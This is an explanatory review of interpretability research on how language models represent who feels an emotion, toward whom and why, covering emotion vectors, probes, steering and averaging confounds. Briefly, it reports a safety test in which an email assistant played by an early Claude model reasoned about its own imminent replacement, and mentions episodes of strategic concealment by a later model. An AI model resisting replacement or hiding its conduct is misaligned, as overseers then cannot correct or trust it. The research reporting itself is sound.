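# How Language Models Represent Who Feels an Emotion and Toward Whom

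## Subject, target and cause of an emotion, and the tools for reading a model

In the sentence "Anna is angry at Ben because the rent is late", Anna is the subject of the emotion, the person who has it. Ben is its target, the person she is angry at, and the late rent is its cause. The speaker is the person who says the sentence, and the addressee is the person who hears it. If Carla says it to Dan, neither of them has to be angry. If Anna tells Ben "I'm angry at you", she is both speaker and subject, and he is both addressee and target.

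Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, turn text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to particular emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that strengthening or weakening some of them changes the model's behaviour. If Anna is angry at Ben, a pattern for anger might mark only that anger matters at this point in the text, or it might also represent Anna, Ben or both. Most research has addressed other questions. For example, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) examined how six models detect that a text is emotional and how they sort emotions into eight classes, which leaves open whose emotion it is and whom it is directed at.

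These experiments do not settle the separate question of whether a model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the same study, acknowledges this.

### How subject, target and cause come apart

Target and cause are easy to confuse, because the person we are angry at has often done the thing that made us angry. *The Case for Syntax* (Landau, 2003) repeats an observation by the linguist David Pesetsky that an article can anger Bill without Bill being angry at it. He may be angry at the government it describes. English speakers accept "The article made Bill angry at the government" but reject "The article angered Bill at the government", so the verb "anger" can take a cause but not a separate target.

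Word order doesn't identify the subject either ("subject" here always means the person with the emotion). Levin and Grafmiller, in *Do You Always Fear What Frightens You?*, compare "Indiana Jones feared the snakes" with "The snakes frightened Indiana Jones". Jones feels the fear in both sentences, but he is the grammatical subject only in the first. A model that assigned the emotion to the first noun would get the second sentence wrong.

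Changing the preposition can also change the target of an emotion, even when the emotion word, the subject and the other person stay the same. A mother who is afraid of her daughter has the daughter as her target, while a mother who is afraid for her daughter fears something else that threatens the daughter, perhaps an illness. Linguists at the University of Birmingham call the person in the daughter's position in the second case a "proxy", and their entry *'V for n'* describes "feel for" as expressing an emotion toward someone or on someone's behalf.

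Anger on someone's behalf also involves a third party. Suppose Ben cheats Carla and Anna is furious with him. Anna is the subject and Ben is the target, while Carla, who was wronged, is neither. *The treatment of emotion vocabulary in FrameNet* (Ruppenhofer, 2018) similarly notes that in FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, the person who takes revenge need not be the injured party. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) makes a related distinction between anger, a response to a slight against oneself, and indignation, a response to the violation of a norm.

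These cases already occur in models. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged a model's activity over stories about anger to obtain a direction they call the "angry" emotion vector. It was active while Claude reasoned about a request to get more money out of young, lower-income players of a mobile game. A person would probably be angry at whoever made the request, on behalf of the players. In another conversation, a user wrote confused technical nonsense and the "afraid" vector rose. The researchers read this as concern about the user's wellbeing, which would be fear for the user. But that reading comes from the surrounding text, and the vector would rise in the same way if the fear were of the user.

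The subject of guilt is also its target. If Ben feels guilty because he forgot to pay the rent, he reproaches himself. The missed payment is the cause, and Anna is the person he wronged. Klinger (2023) notes in *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* that people who feel guilt or pride tend to judge themselves responsible for what happened. Zare, however, follows a distinction from psychology in which shame is about the self and guilt is about the act. On that view, calling Ben the target of his own guilt is a convenient simplification.

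Philosophers say that emotions have intentionality, meaning that they are about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of object an emotion can have. A target object is a specific entity, such as Mary when someone loves Mary. A propositional object is a fact or state of affairs. For example, a person can be angry that their life has turned out a certain way without being angry at anyone. A person can also be depressed without being depressed about any entity or fact. Some philosophers call such states moods and deny that they are emotions, while others, including Peter Goldie, hold that a mood takes the whole world as its object. The cause of an emotion need not be an object of either kind. If Anna snaps at Ben because she slept badly, the bad night helped cause her anger, but her anger is not about the night.

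Shargel's *Emotions Without Objects* disputes the consensus that emotions have objects. On Shargel's criterion, a state has a particular object only if it affects thought and behaviour in ways specific to that object. Being caused by the object is not enough. Shargel relies on an experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues, who had people recall events that had made them angry, sad or happy and then estimate how common various unrelated events were. Among people who did not enjoy mental effort, the induced emotion raised estimates for events of the matching kind, so that anger raised estimates of offences. People who enjoyed mental effort tended to overcorrect. Shargel concludes that anger affects judgement about offences in general, and that a separate process of correction makes it look aimed at one person. One experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim about people, but the criterion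 is still useful because it can be applied to a model. A pattern for "anger at Ben" should affect how the model treats Ben in a way that it does not affect how the model treats Carla.

### Emotion role labelling

Researchers in language processing have marked these distinctions in text for years, a task they call emotion role labelling. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of annotated news headlines, uses four roles: the experiencer (the subject), the cue (the words that express the emotion), the target and the stimulus (the cause). For an earlier collection, Saif Mohammad and colleagues annotated 4,058 tweets from before the 2012 US presidential election. The experiencer is mostly the tweet's author, so the data hardly separate subject from speaker. For another earlier collection, Evgeny Kim and Roman Klinger instead annotated 1,720 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books,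 where the narrator can describe the feelings of several characters.

Most emotion software ignores the roles. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) points out that the usual task is to identify either the writer's emotion or the one a text produces in its readers. Even these two can differ, as in Klinger's example of someone who wrote about organizing a funeral service for an aunt. Most readers inferred sadness, but the writer had felt proud.

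Sentiment analysis, which studies opinions about products and people, distinguishes an opinion holder from an opinion target, but these roles do not correspond exactly to those of emotion. Klinger argues that an opinion usually follows a conscious evaluation, whereas an emotion can arise involuntarily, and that an opinion target may correspond to either the target or the cause of an emotion. A dataset with "target" labels from sentiment analysis could therefore mix targets with causes, which we need to keep separate here.

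In 2023 Klinger described detecting the cause and target of emotions in fiction as very challenging, and knew of no system that recovered the whole structure of who feels what, toward whom and why. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, have since built a test of 3,746 questions on 646 video clips. In one clip, a customer tells a shop employee that he is about to steal a pair of shoes. The annotators recorded surprise and anxiety, with the employee as subject, the customer as object and the announcement as the external part of the cause. They also recorded that the employee stays friendly on the surface and that the customer leaves more confident. Models did substantially worse than people, and a common error was to mistake the friendly manner for the real feeling.

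Such tests score a model's answers without examining its internal patterns, but they point to a possible problem for anyone who does examine them. *Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets* (2020) raises the possibility that the presence of a target limits which emotions can occur. If love in a set of texts is mostly directed at relatives and anger mostly at landlords, a measurement of the emotion alone will predict the target quite well.

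### Reading a model's activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer revises the list, partly through attention, a mechanism that brings in information from other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the usual kind of model, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so in "Anna is angry at Ben", the activation at "Ben" can contain information about Anna and her anger, but the activation at "angry" is computed without any information from "Ben".

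One can picture an activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction in that space is an arrow, and a widely used working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that models encode many properties along such arrows. To measure how far an activation h extends along a direction d, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

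s = h · d

In a toy two-dimensional space where anger lies along (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) has an anger score of 3, its component along that direction. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) computes a score for empathy in the same way.

Cosine similarity compares two arrows while ignoring their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In the toy example, the activation has length 5, so its cosine similarity with the anger direction is 3/5, or 0.6. A value of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a value near 0 between two "anger" directions means they are little more alike than two random ones.

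A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as

ŷ = Wᵀx + b

where x is the activation, W holds one column of learned weights for each emotion, b is a list of constants and ŷ contains one score per emotion. The highest score is the probe's guess. That study found the strongest emotion signals in the middle layers, across several families of models. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found much the same in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, where a probe at layer 11 named the right emotion for 63.6% of examples held out of its training. Nothing restricts the method to emotions. With other labels, the same equation can be trained to predict the subject or the target.

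A successful probe shows that information can be read from the model, but doesn't show that the model uses it. In the same Llama study, the match with the emotion weakened between the user's message and the model's response in 77% of examples.

To test for use, researchers turn to steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs,

h′ = h + αd

with α setting the strength, and watch what changes. Sofroniew and colleagues steered while Claude read descriptions of activities it had to choose between. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, on the Elo scale that chess players use for ratings, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The effect attached to particular activities because the researchers had steered only on the tokens that described them. Steering of this kind shows that the emotion pattern matters to the choice,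 but the researchers supplied its object themselves, by choosing where to add it.

### Four hypotheses about what a pattern records

The simplest possibility is that a model encodes only the emotion, with one direction for anger regardless of who is angry or at whom. Such a model could still answer "Who is Anna angry at?" correctly, because attention can retrieve who did what from the tokens for the names. A correct answer therefore isn't evidence that the pattern for anger contains a target. This hypothesis would gain support if a single direction detected anger equally well across subjects, speakers and targets, while probes for subject and target performed at chance on the same activations. It is hard to establish that subject and target are absent, though, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe misses or at another token.

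A second hypothesis is that the model also distinguishes emotions by conversational role, with one direction for the anger of the participant whose turn it is processing and another for the anger of the other participant. Low cosine similarity between the two directions would support this, provided both still work when different people fill the roles. The hypothesis can be tested with dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions vary independently.

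The model may instead bind the emotion to a particular person. Anna's anger would then stay linked to her across turns and in stories where she never speaks, and a later mention of her would bring back anger while a mention of calm Carla would not. Researchers can test this with texts that give two named people different emotions and then refer to each again. Role and person are easy to confuse when the person is the model's own character. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of harm aimed at models, could not determine whether activations at the start of a reply reflected the reply position or the model's representation of itself.

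The last hypothesis is that the model encodes the emotion together with its target, so that it represents anger at Ben differently from anger at Carla. A difference in activations would be weak evidence for this, because the name "Ben" affects the activations whatever role he plays. Role swaps such as "Anna is angry at Ben" and "Ben is angry at Anna" would give better evidence, because both sentences use the same words. A probe should then identify the target even among people who were absent from its training texts. Steering would add the kind of evidence needed to meet Shargel's criterion if it could redirect Anna's anger from Ben to Carla and leave her just as angry.

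The table compares the predictions. In the starting case, Anna is angry at Carla while talking to Ben, and the researcher reads the activations on Anna's turn. Each column changes one detail of this case, and each entry gives the direction along which the anger should then lie.

| What the model encodes | Read Ben's turn; Anna is still the angry one | Ben is angry at Carla instead; read Ben's turn | Anna is angry at Dan instead; read Anna's turn |
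|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion alone | Same | Same | Same |
| Emotion and conversational role | Different | Same | Same |
| Emotion and person | Same | Different | Same |
| Emotion and target | Same | Same | Different |

More than one hypothesis can be true of the same model. If a model bound anger to both Anna and Carla, we would see a change in the last two columns. A model might also use different schemes at different layers.

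## How emotion vectors are extracted and what averaging leaves out

An emotion vector is a difference between average activations, so what it can capture about who feels an emotion and toward whom depends on the texts used to compute those averages. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories, then ran the same model on the stories and recorded its activations.

### From stories to a vector

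The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 one-line topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence". For each combination of word and topic, Claude wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 overall. The prompt prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. Without this rule, the "angry" vector might have done little more than detect the word "angry".

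The researchers then turned each story into a single list of numbers by averaging the activations at a given layer across all tokens from the 50th onward, assuming that the emotion is apparent by then. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. This averaging already weakens patterns that appear on only a few tokens. In a 150-token story, the average covers about 100 tokens, so a pattern present only on the five tokens naming the target shrinks to a twentieth of its size.

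Next, they averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion. If a(e) is the result for emotion e, and ā is the mean of these results over all 171 emotions, the vector is

v(e) = a(e) − ā

Subtracting ā, the mean over all the emotions, removes what all the stories have in common, such as being English fiction by Claude. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) uses eight emotions and subtracts from each the mean of the other seven instead. Both methods give vectors in the same direction, because leaving e out of a mean over n emotions only multiplies the vector by n/(n − 1).

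The resulting vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and applied principal component analysis to the model's activations on them. This technique finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The researchers kept enough of these directions to account for 50% of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, give the formula for this step, which in the notation used here is

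v′(e) = v(e) − Σ (v(e) · p) p

where the sum runs over the removed directions p, each of length 1.

It isn't clear what this step removes. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that the step removed 18% of the vectors' variance. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) suggests that the removed directions carry information about word frequency, text length and formatting, but does not measure this. Khan and colleagues warn that the step may also discard relevant information, so they report results with and without it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their qualitative results for Claude held either way.

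### What survives the averaging

To see what the averages keep, it helps to split an activation into parts. Suppose a story has emotion e, subject s and target t. We can write its activation, averaged over tokens, as

h = m + E(e) + S(s) + T(t) + ES(e, s) + ET(e, t) + ST(s, t) + EST(e, s, t) + r

Here m is the average over all combinations. E(e) is what the emotion adds, S(s) is what the subject adds, and T(t) is what the target adds. The terms with two or three letters are interactions. For example, ET(anger, Ben) is whatever anger at Ben adds beyond what anger and Ben as a target each usually add. Everything else, including topic and wording, goes into r.

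By convention, each lettered term averages to zero over each of its arguments, so ET(anger, t) averages to zero over all targets t. Analysis of variance uses the same decomposition. It doesn't assume that the model combines the factors additively, because the interaction terms include any departure from additivity.

Suppose the stories are balanced, meaning that each emotion occurs equally often with every combination of subject and target, and that r averages out. The average over the anger stories is then m + E(anger), because all the other terms cancel. The mean over emotions is m, which leaves

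v(anger) = E(anger)

Averaging over a balanced set of stories cancels the target terms, however large they are. A model with a separate pattern for anger at each person could therefore yield exactly the same "angry" vector as a model with no such patterns. The vector is free of target effects, so it can't show whether the model represents targets. To measure ET, a researcher would have to compare targets within each emotion.

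If the stories are unbalanced, some of the target terms remain. Let q(t|e) be the share of stories for emotion e that have target t, and let q̄(t) be the mean of that share over all emotions. Leaving subjects aside, the vector becomes

v(e) = E(e) + Σ [q(t|e) − q̄(t)] T(t) + I(e)

where the sum runs over targets and I(e) is what remains of the interactions. A target thus enters the vector to the extent that it is more common with this emotion than with the others.

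An imbalance shared by all emotions has a subtler effect. If every story in the set had another person as its target, the T terms would cancel, but the ET interaction terms would not. The vector labeled "angry" would be E(anger) + ET(anger, other person), which represents anger at other people specifically.

A small example shows the size of such effects. Take two emotions, anger and pride, and two targets, another person and oneself. People can be angry at themselves and proud of someone else, so all four combinations make sense. Let each activation have three numbers:

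- The first is 2 for anger and −2 for pride.
- The second is 1 if the target is another person and −1 if it is oneself.
- The third is an interaction, equal to 1 for anger at another person and for pride in oneself, and −1 otherwise.

With balanced stories, the average for anger is (2, 0, 0) and the average for pride is (−2, 0, 0), so the anger vector is (2, 0, 0). Suppose instead that another person is the target in 90% of the anger stories but only 30% of the pride stories. The averages become (2, 0.8, 0.8) for anger and (−2, −0.4, 0.4) for pride. Subtracting their mean, (0, 0.2, 0.6), from the anger average gives an anger vector of (2, 0.6, 0.2).

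| Passage | Activation | Score on balanced vector (2, 0, 0) | Score on unbalanced vector (2, 0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at another person | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 4.8 |
| Anger at oneself | (2, −1, −1) | 4 | 3.2 |
| Pride in another person | (−2, 1, −1) | −4 | −3.6 |
| Pride in oneself | (−2, −1, 1) | −4 | −4.4 |

On the unbalanced vector, anger at another person scores 50% higher than anger at oneself, although the emotion component is the same in both. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the model represents people as angrier at others than at themselves. An unemotional passage with the activation (0, 1, 0) would also get an anger score of 0.6, just because it involves another person in the right role. The balanced vector gives both kinds of anger a score of 4, although the model in this example does distinguish them.

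### The targets in the published stories

In their published prompt, Sofroniew and colleagues ask Claude for a story that follows "a character who is feeling" the given emotion. The prompt therefore specifies who feels the emotion, but its target depends on what Claude writes. They also ask for a mix of first-person and third-person narration but don't set the proportions for each emotion.

Averaging over many stories should mostly remove the identities of individual characters. A man called Marcus, for example, is the subject of sample stories for "desperate", "surprised", "calm", "loving", "inspired" and "proud", so his name doesn't indicate the emotion. But nearly every story attributes the emotion to the character in focus. Hollowell hand-checked 300 newly generated stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the right emotion. Of the other two, one only implied the emotion and one depicted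 a different emotion, so neither gave the intended emotion to another character instead. By the reasoning above, the "angry" vector is strictly a vector for the anger of the character in focus. How well it detects anyone else's anger can't be determined from the stories alone, which is one reason to compare it with vectors from dialogues in which the researchers set each speaker's emotion separately.

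Targets are less likely to average out. The appendix prints five randomly selected stories for each of twelve emotions, and in four of the five "angry" stories the target is clearly another person:

- a father who gave up his own plans and then mocked his child's;
- a mother who cut her daughter out of the family photographs;
- a rich neighbour who had pleaded hard times to split the cost of snow removal;
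- a neighbour who ignored three requests to trim a tree.

In the fifth, a woman finds an old letter explaining why she had decided to leave her husband, and remembers that she stayed for 23 years. She seems angry mostly at herself, though her husband and son are possible targets too.

The five "loving" stories are about a dog, a partner, a daughter, a mentor and a pair of friends, and none is about love for oneself. All five "guilty" stories are about the subject's own conduct, as we would expect if the subject of guilt is also its target. No choice of stories could balance guilt toward oneself with guilt toward others. Five stories per emotion are far too few to estimate how often each emotion is directed at oneself or at others in the full set, but the direction of the imbalance is unsurprising.

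Using the same 100 topics for all 171 emotions removes part of the problem. Many of the topics already involve a friend, neighbour or relative, so the mere presence of another person largely cancels out, but the role that person plays does not. One topic reads "Someone finds their parent's draft letter of resignation from decades ago". In an "angry" story that seems to come from it, the narrator smashes up the garage in fury at the father. In a "sad" one, a son reads his father's letter and thinks about the life his father gave up when he was born. Both stories have a father, a child and a letter, but the father is the target of anger only in the first.

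The "guilty" stories also include the people wronged, such as a contractor who nearly died and neighbours who live next to a fire hazard. A vector that separates anger from guilt could therefore partly reflect whether the other person did the harm or suffered it.

The mean ā also includes emotions such as "calm", "sleepy" and "bored", which usually aren't directed at a person. The "angry" and "loving" vectors may therefore share a component for emotions toward someone else, even though anger is unpleasant and love is pleasant. The cleaning step would probably leave most of this component, because nobody in the neutral dialogues is angry at or fond of anybody. Neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Hollowell report sorting their stories by target, so we don't know how large the component is.

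Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds from the dataset probably remain. To check whether the vectors carried the stories' plots, they steered Claude with the vectors while it answered the question "What just happened?" Claude did not invent events from the stories, which suggests that the vectors don't carry plots. However, a vector could still carry a general sense that someone is to blame without this showing up in Claude's answer.

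Other features of a situation could enter the vectors in the same way. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that the vectors may be projections of a richer representation of the situation onto human emotion categories. An "angry" vector might then partly track situations in which one party has wronged another. Peiris proposes testing this on a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, by measuring emotion vector activity in some episodes of strategic concealment. Anthropic had examined those episodes only with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many learned features. If those features were active but the emotion vectors were not, the emotion vectors would not capture the structure that matters in those episodes.

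### Replications in other models

The extraction method yields an orderly set of vectors. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors, the first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ordered the emotions roughly from fear to joy. It had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second component accounted for 15% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of arousal (how activated a person is). Both correlations use the 45 emotions that had human ratings.

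Several researchers have repeated the extraction on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Study | Model | Stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, first study | Gemma 2 27B base | 205,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell, second study | Six Gemma 2 models | 205,200 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
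| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Two sets of 1,539 | Up to 0.76 | Up to 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Two sets of 1,539 | Up to 0.83 | Up to 0.41 |

Van der Ben and colleagues report their best figures across layers, while the other figures come from one layer chosen in advance. Hollowell's first study used a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, so the valence structure doesn't depend on a model having an assistant character.

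*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotions in twelve small models. The pattern of similarities between emotions agreed closely across five mature model families, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Khan and colleagues replaced the stories with 7,417 human-written texts from GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with emotion labels. In two small Qwen models, classifiers using only each tweet's scores on eight emotion vectors told positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Online comments probably have their own imbalance, because the person feeling the emotion is usually the writer.

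Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used the full 205,200-story design on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios that never named it, and 57 of the 171 vectors had their own emotion word among the 20 output tokens they promoted most. Steering with emotions associated with the model's preferred activities lowered an activity's score, whereas in Claude it had raised it. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's strong suppression of unsafe activities under positive steering. The "content" vector changed scores by only about 5 points, compared with 212 for "blissful" in Claude.

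None of these studies tests for targets, and the valence axis cannot distinguish anger at Ben from anger at Carla because both are equally unpleasant. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma4-31B with 171,000 stories, found that the second component does not match arousal well and that it separates words like "vindictive" and "spiteful" from words like "serene" and "nostalgic". Since vindictiveness is directed at someone and serenity need not be, the component might partly reflect whether an emotion is directed at another person, although nobody has tested this by varying the target.

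The results on arousal also show that the choice of stories affects the vectors. Van der Ben and colleagues had each of their two models write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 in one model and 0.41 in the other with Gemma's stories, but never rose above 0.21 in either with Apertus's. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from the texts. If the writer's habits can affect how well the vectors capture arousal, they can presumably also introduce typical targets of an emotion into the vectors.

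Hollowell's first study also included a baseline that limits what we can conclude about roles from the orderly geometry. Before its first layer runs, a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, which is the same in every context. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these embeddings alone, using the same stories. The correlation with valence was still 0.48, and the cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" was 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the main layer. The similarities among all 171 emotions matched those at the main layer with a score of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

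An average of embeddings ignores word order, so "Anna is angry at Ben" and "Ben is angry at Anna" get essentially the same vector. Structure that this baseline reproduces is therefore not evidence that the model tracks who is angry at whom. Arousal was the exception, which the baseline reproduced poorly. Its correlation was only 0.18 in the embeddings, compared with 0.67 at the main layer, so the network must build most of it from context.

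The token where a vector is most active is a poor guide to the emotion's target. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 documents and recorded each vector's highest-scoring token. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a function word such as "the", or blank space. The share of uninformative peaks could be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining peaks, on content words, fitted the emotion. In a separate comparison, 66.0% of the peaks for 200 random directions fell on non-content tokens, against 51.5% for the emotion vectors. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the highest score fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. The passages around the peaks usually did fit the emotion, so the peaks are more useful for finding emotional passages than for finding the relevant word.

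Numbers were the most common kind of peak. In 36 cases the number was part of a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a chat log. Hollowell observes that these 36 emotions, which include humiliation, outrage and gratitude, all concern how one person relates to another or appears to them. That would be consistent with the vectors carrying some information about the people involved. But eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same placeholder in a single document, so the 36 cases are far from independent. Placeholders may also score high for reasons unrelated to emotion. Even if a peak on a name did reflect emotion, it wouldn't show whether that person feels the emotion or is its target.

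## Whose emotion is active at each point in a text

Researchers compute an emotion vector from averages over whole stories, but they can score it on every token of a new text, and the scores change from one phrase to the next. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the vectors follow the operative emotion, the one most relevant to the current passage and to the words that come next. That emotion may belong to someone else a sentence later, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the scores do not follow one person throughout a text, such as the assistant character that Claude plays.

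In a safety test by Sofroniew and colleagues, the same "desperate" vector represented first an executive's desperation and then that of Alex, a company's email assistant played by an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vector was active when Alex read messages in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. It became active again when Alex reasoned about the few minutes left before its own replacement, and subsided when Alex went back to ordinary emails. Similarly, when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

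Steering experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers asked Claude how an unspecified man felt, started its answer with "He feels", and added one emotion vector at a time. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely. With the "desperate" vector, Claude described a man who kept begging and had called 58 times. When the researchers asked Claude about itself and started its answer with "I feel", the matching word again became more likely, but the longer answers showed the emotion less clearly. With the "angry" vector, for example, Claude wrote that it seemed to be functioning properly. The pronoun determines who has the emotion, but the vector's effect still depends on which pronoun is used.

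### The end of the user's message and the start of the reply

In many conversations the user and the assistant have similar emotions, for instance when a user shares good news and Claude congratulates them. Such conversations can't show whose emotion a vector follows. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the user's and the assistant's emotions should differ. In one, the user is nervous about AI. In others, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, dismisses weeks of chest pain, or complains that Claude's last answer was useless. Every prompt ends with "What do you think?"

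The researchers compared the vectors' scores at the full stop just before that question with their scores at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.11. It would have been high if the vectors carried the user's emotion forward, or if they represented the Assistant's emotion during both turns. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases. How other vectors changed depended on whether the Assistant would be expected to share the user's emotion, as with excitement about 3,000-year-old honey, or to stay calm, as with criticism.

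They then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over those tokens. The scores at the colon correlated with these averages at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the user's full stop. So much of the reply's emotional tone is already represented at the colon, before the model writes the reply.

The three correlations are hard to reconcile. Given the 0.59 and the 0.87, the third could be no lower than about 0.115 on the same data, and it would be that low only if the reply's scores were an exact weighted sum of the two earlier sets, which is unlikely for sampled text. The researchers probably computed the 0.11 over a different selection of emotions, so it is best to treat it as a separate result.

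The 0.87 correlation is also limited evidence because the researchers measured the reply's emotion with the same vectors, not with independent ratings of the text. Some vectors, such as "loving", may be high at the start of nearly any reply, which alone would raise the correlation. With only eight prompts, it is hard to tell how much of the match is specific to each conversation.

Comparing Claude before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant with a particular character, gives better evidence that the colon reflects the Assistant. In one prompt, a user calls Claude basically perfect. At the colon, "happy", "excited" and "jubilant" scored lower in the post-trained model than in the earlier one, while "vulnerable", "uneasy" and "troubled" scored higher. The earlier model replied that it was flattered, and the post-trained model replied that such praise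 made it a bit uncomfortable. Both models received the same message, so the user's enthusiasm can't explain the difference. The comparison assumes that the vectors, which the researchers computed on the post-trained model, represent the same emotions in the earlier one.

### How context enters across the layers

A "local" emotion vector responds mostly to the nearest words in early layers, but to much more of the context in later layers. In one test, a user says that their ten-year marriage has been either really "hard" or really "good" lately, and then describes a big anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed most between the two versions at the word "hard" or "good", and hardly at all during the description of the party. In late layers, a difference remained during the description. It peaked at "throwing", in "We're throwing a big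 anniversary party", and continued at a low level through the rest.

The party sentence is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the earlier word, through attention. The difference was very pronounced at the colon, where Claude has to respond to either a happy couple or a struggling one. The test shows that the emotional context can last for about a sentence within one person's turn, but not whether it would last through several pages on other subjects.

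The negation test compares a user who feels some emotion now with one who does not. At the emotion word itself, early layers scored both versions about equally, as expected if they respond only to the word. By the late layers, the score for the negated version fell nearly to zero, while the score for the other version stayed strongly positive. At "now", the end of the statement, even early layers separated the two versions, but at the colon after "Assistant", only later layers did. The researchers conclude that early layers encode the literal content and later layers encode the meaning that matters for the response.

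Emotional information also builds up with depth in other models. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on the last token of Reddit-style messages to sort them into six emotions and neutral. Accuracy rose from the chance level of 14% before the first layer to a peak of 80% in Qwen3-4B and 78% in LLaMA 3.2-3B. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* found that the signal in Llama 3.2 1B also grew steadily over the last five tokens of a text. Later tokens can draw on more of the text, so a low score early in a sentence may only mean that the relevant words have not yet appeared.

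### Terror in a cheerful message

In most of the examples so far, someone in the text has the emotion. The Tylenol prompt is an exception. A user writes that they feel really great, have just taken some Tylenol, and that all their pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, and the two messages differ only by that one digit.

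At the digit, early layers showed no systematic difference between the versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was higher for 8,000 mg, even on the user's own tokens, and the difference peaked at the start of the reply. The user expresses no fear in either version. A monitoring tool that used the vector to measure the speaker's feelings would therefore label the user as terrified, although the user has just said the opposite.

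An earlier version of the test could not have shown this, because the researchers scored only the colon just before the reply. In that version, the user mentioned taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. The score for the "afraid" vector rose with the dose and the score for "calm" fell, but these changes could have reflected only the worried reply that followed. Scores on the user's tokens are harder to explain that way, because most of those tokens come before more of the user's words, not the reply.

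Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the "terrified" scores as the model's assessment of the situation. The vector could also reflect early preparation for an alarmed reply, or the fear the user would feel if they understood the danger. If the emotion is fear for the user, its subject would be the Assistant, or perhaps any informed reader, and its target would be the overdose. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it varies only the dose. A story in which a cheerful character takes 8,000 mg and nobody responds would remove the need to prepare an alarmed reply. A prompt in which the user gave the tablets to a friend would separate the speaker from the person in danger.

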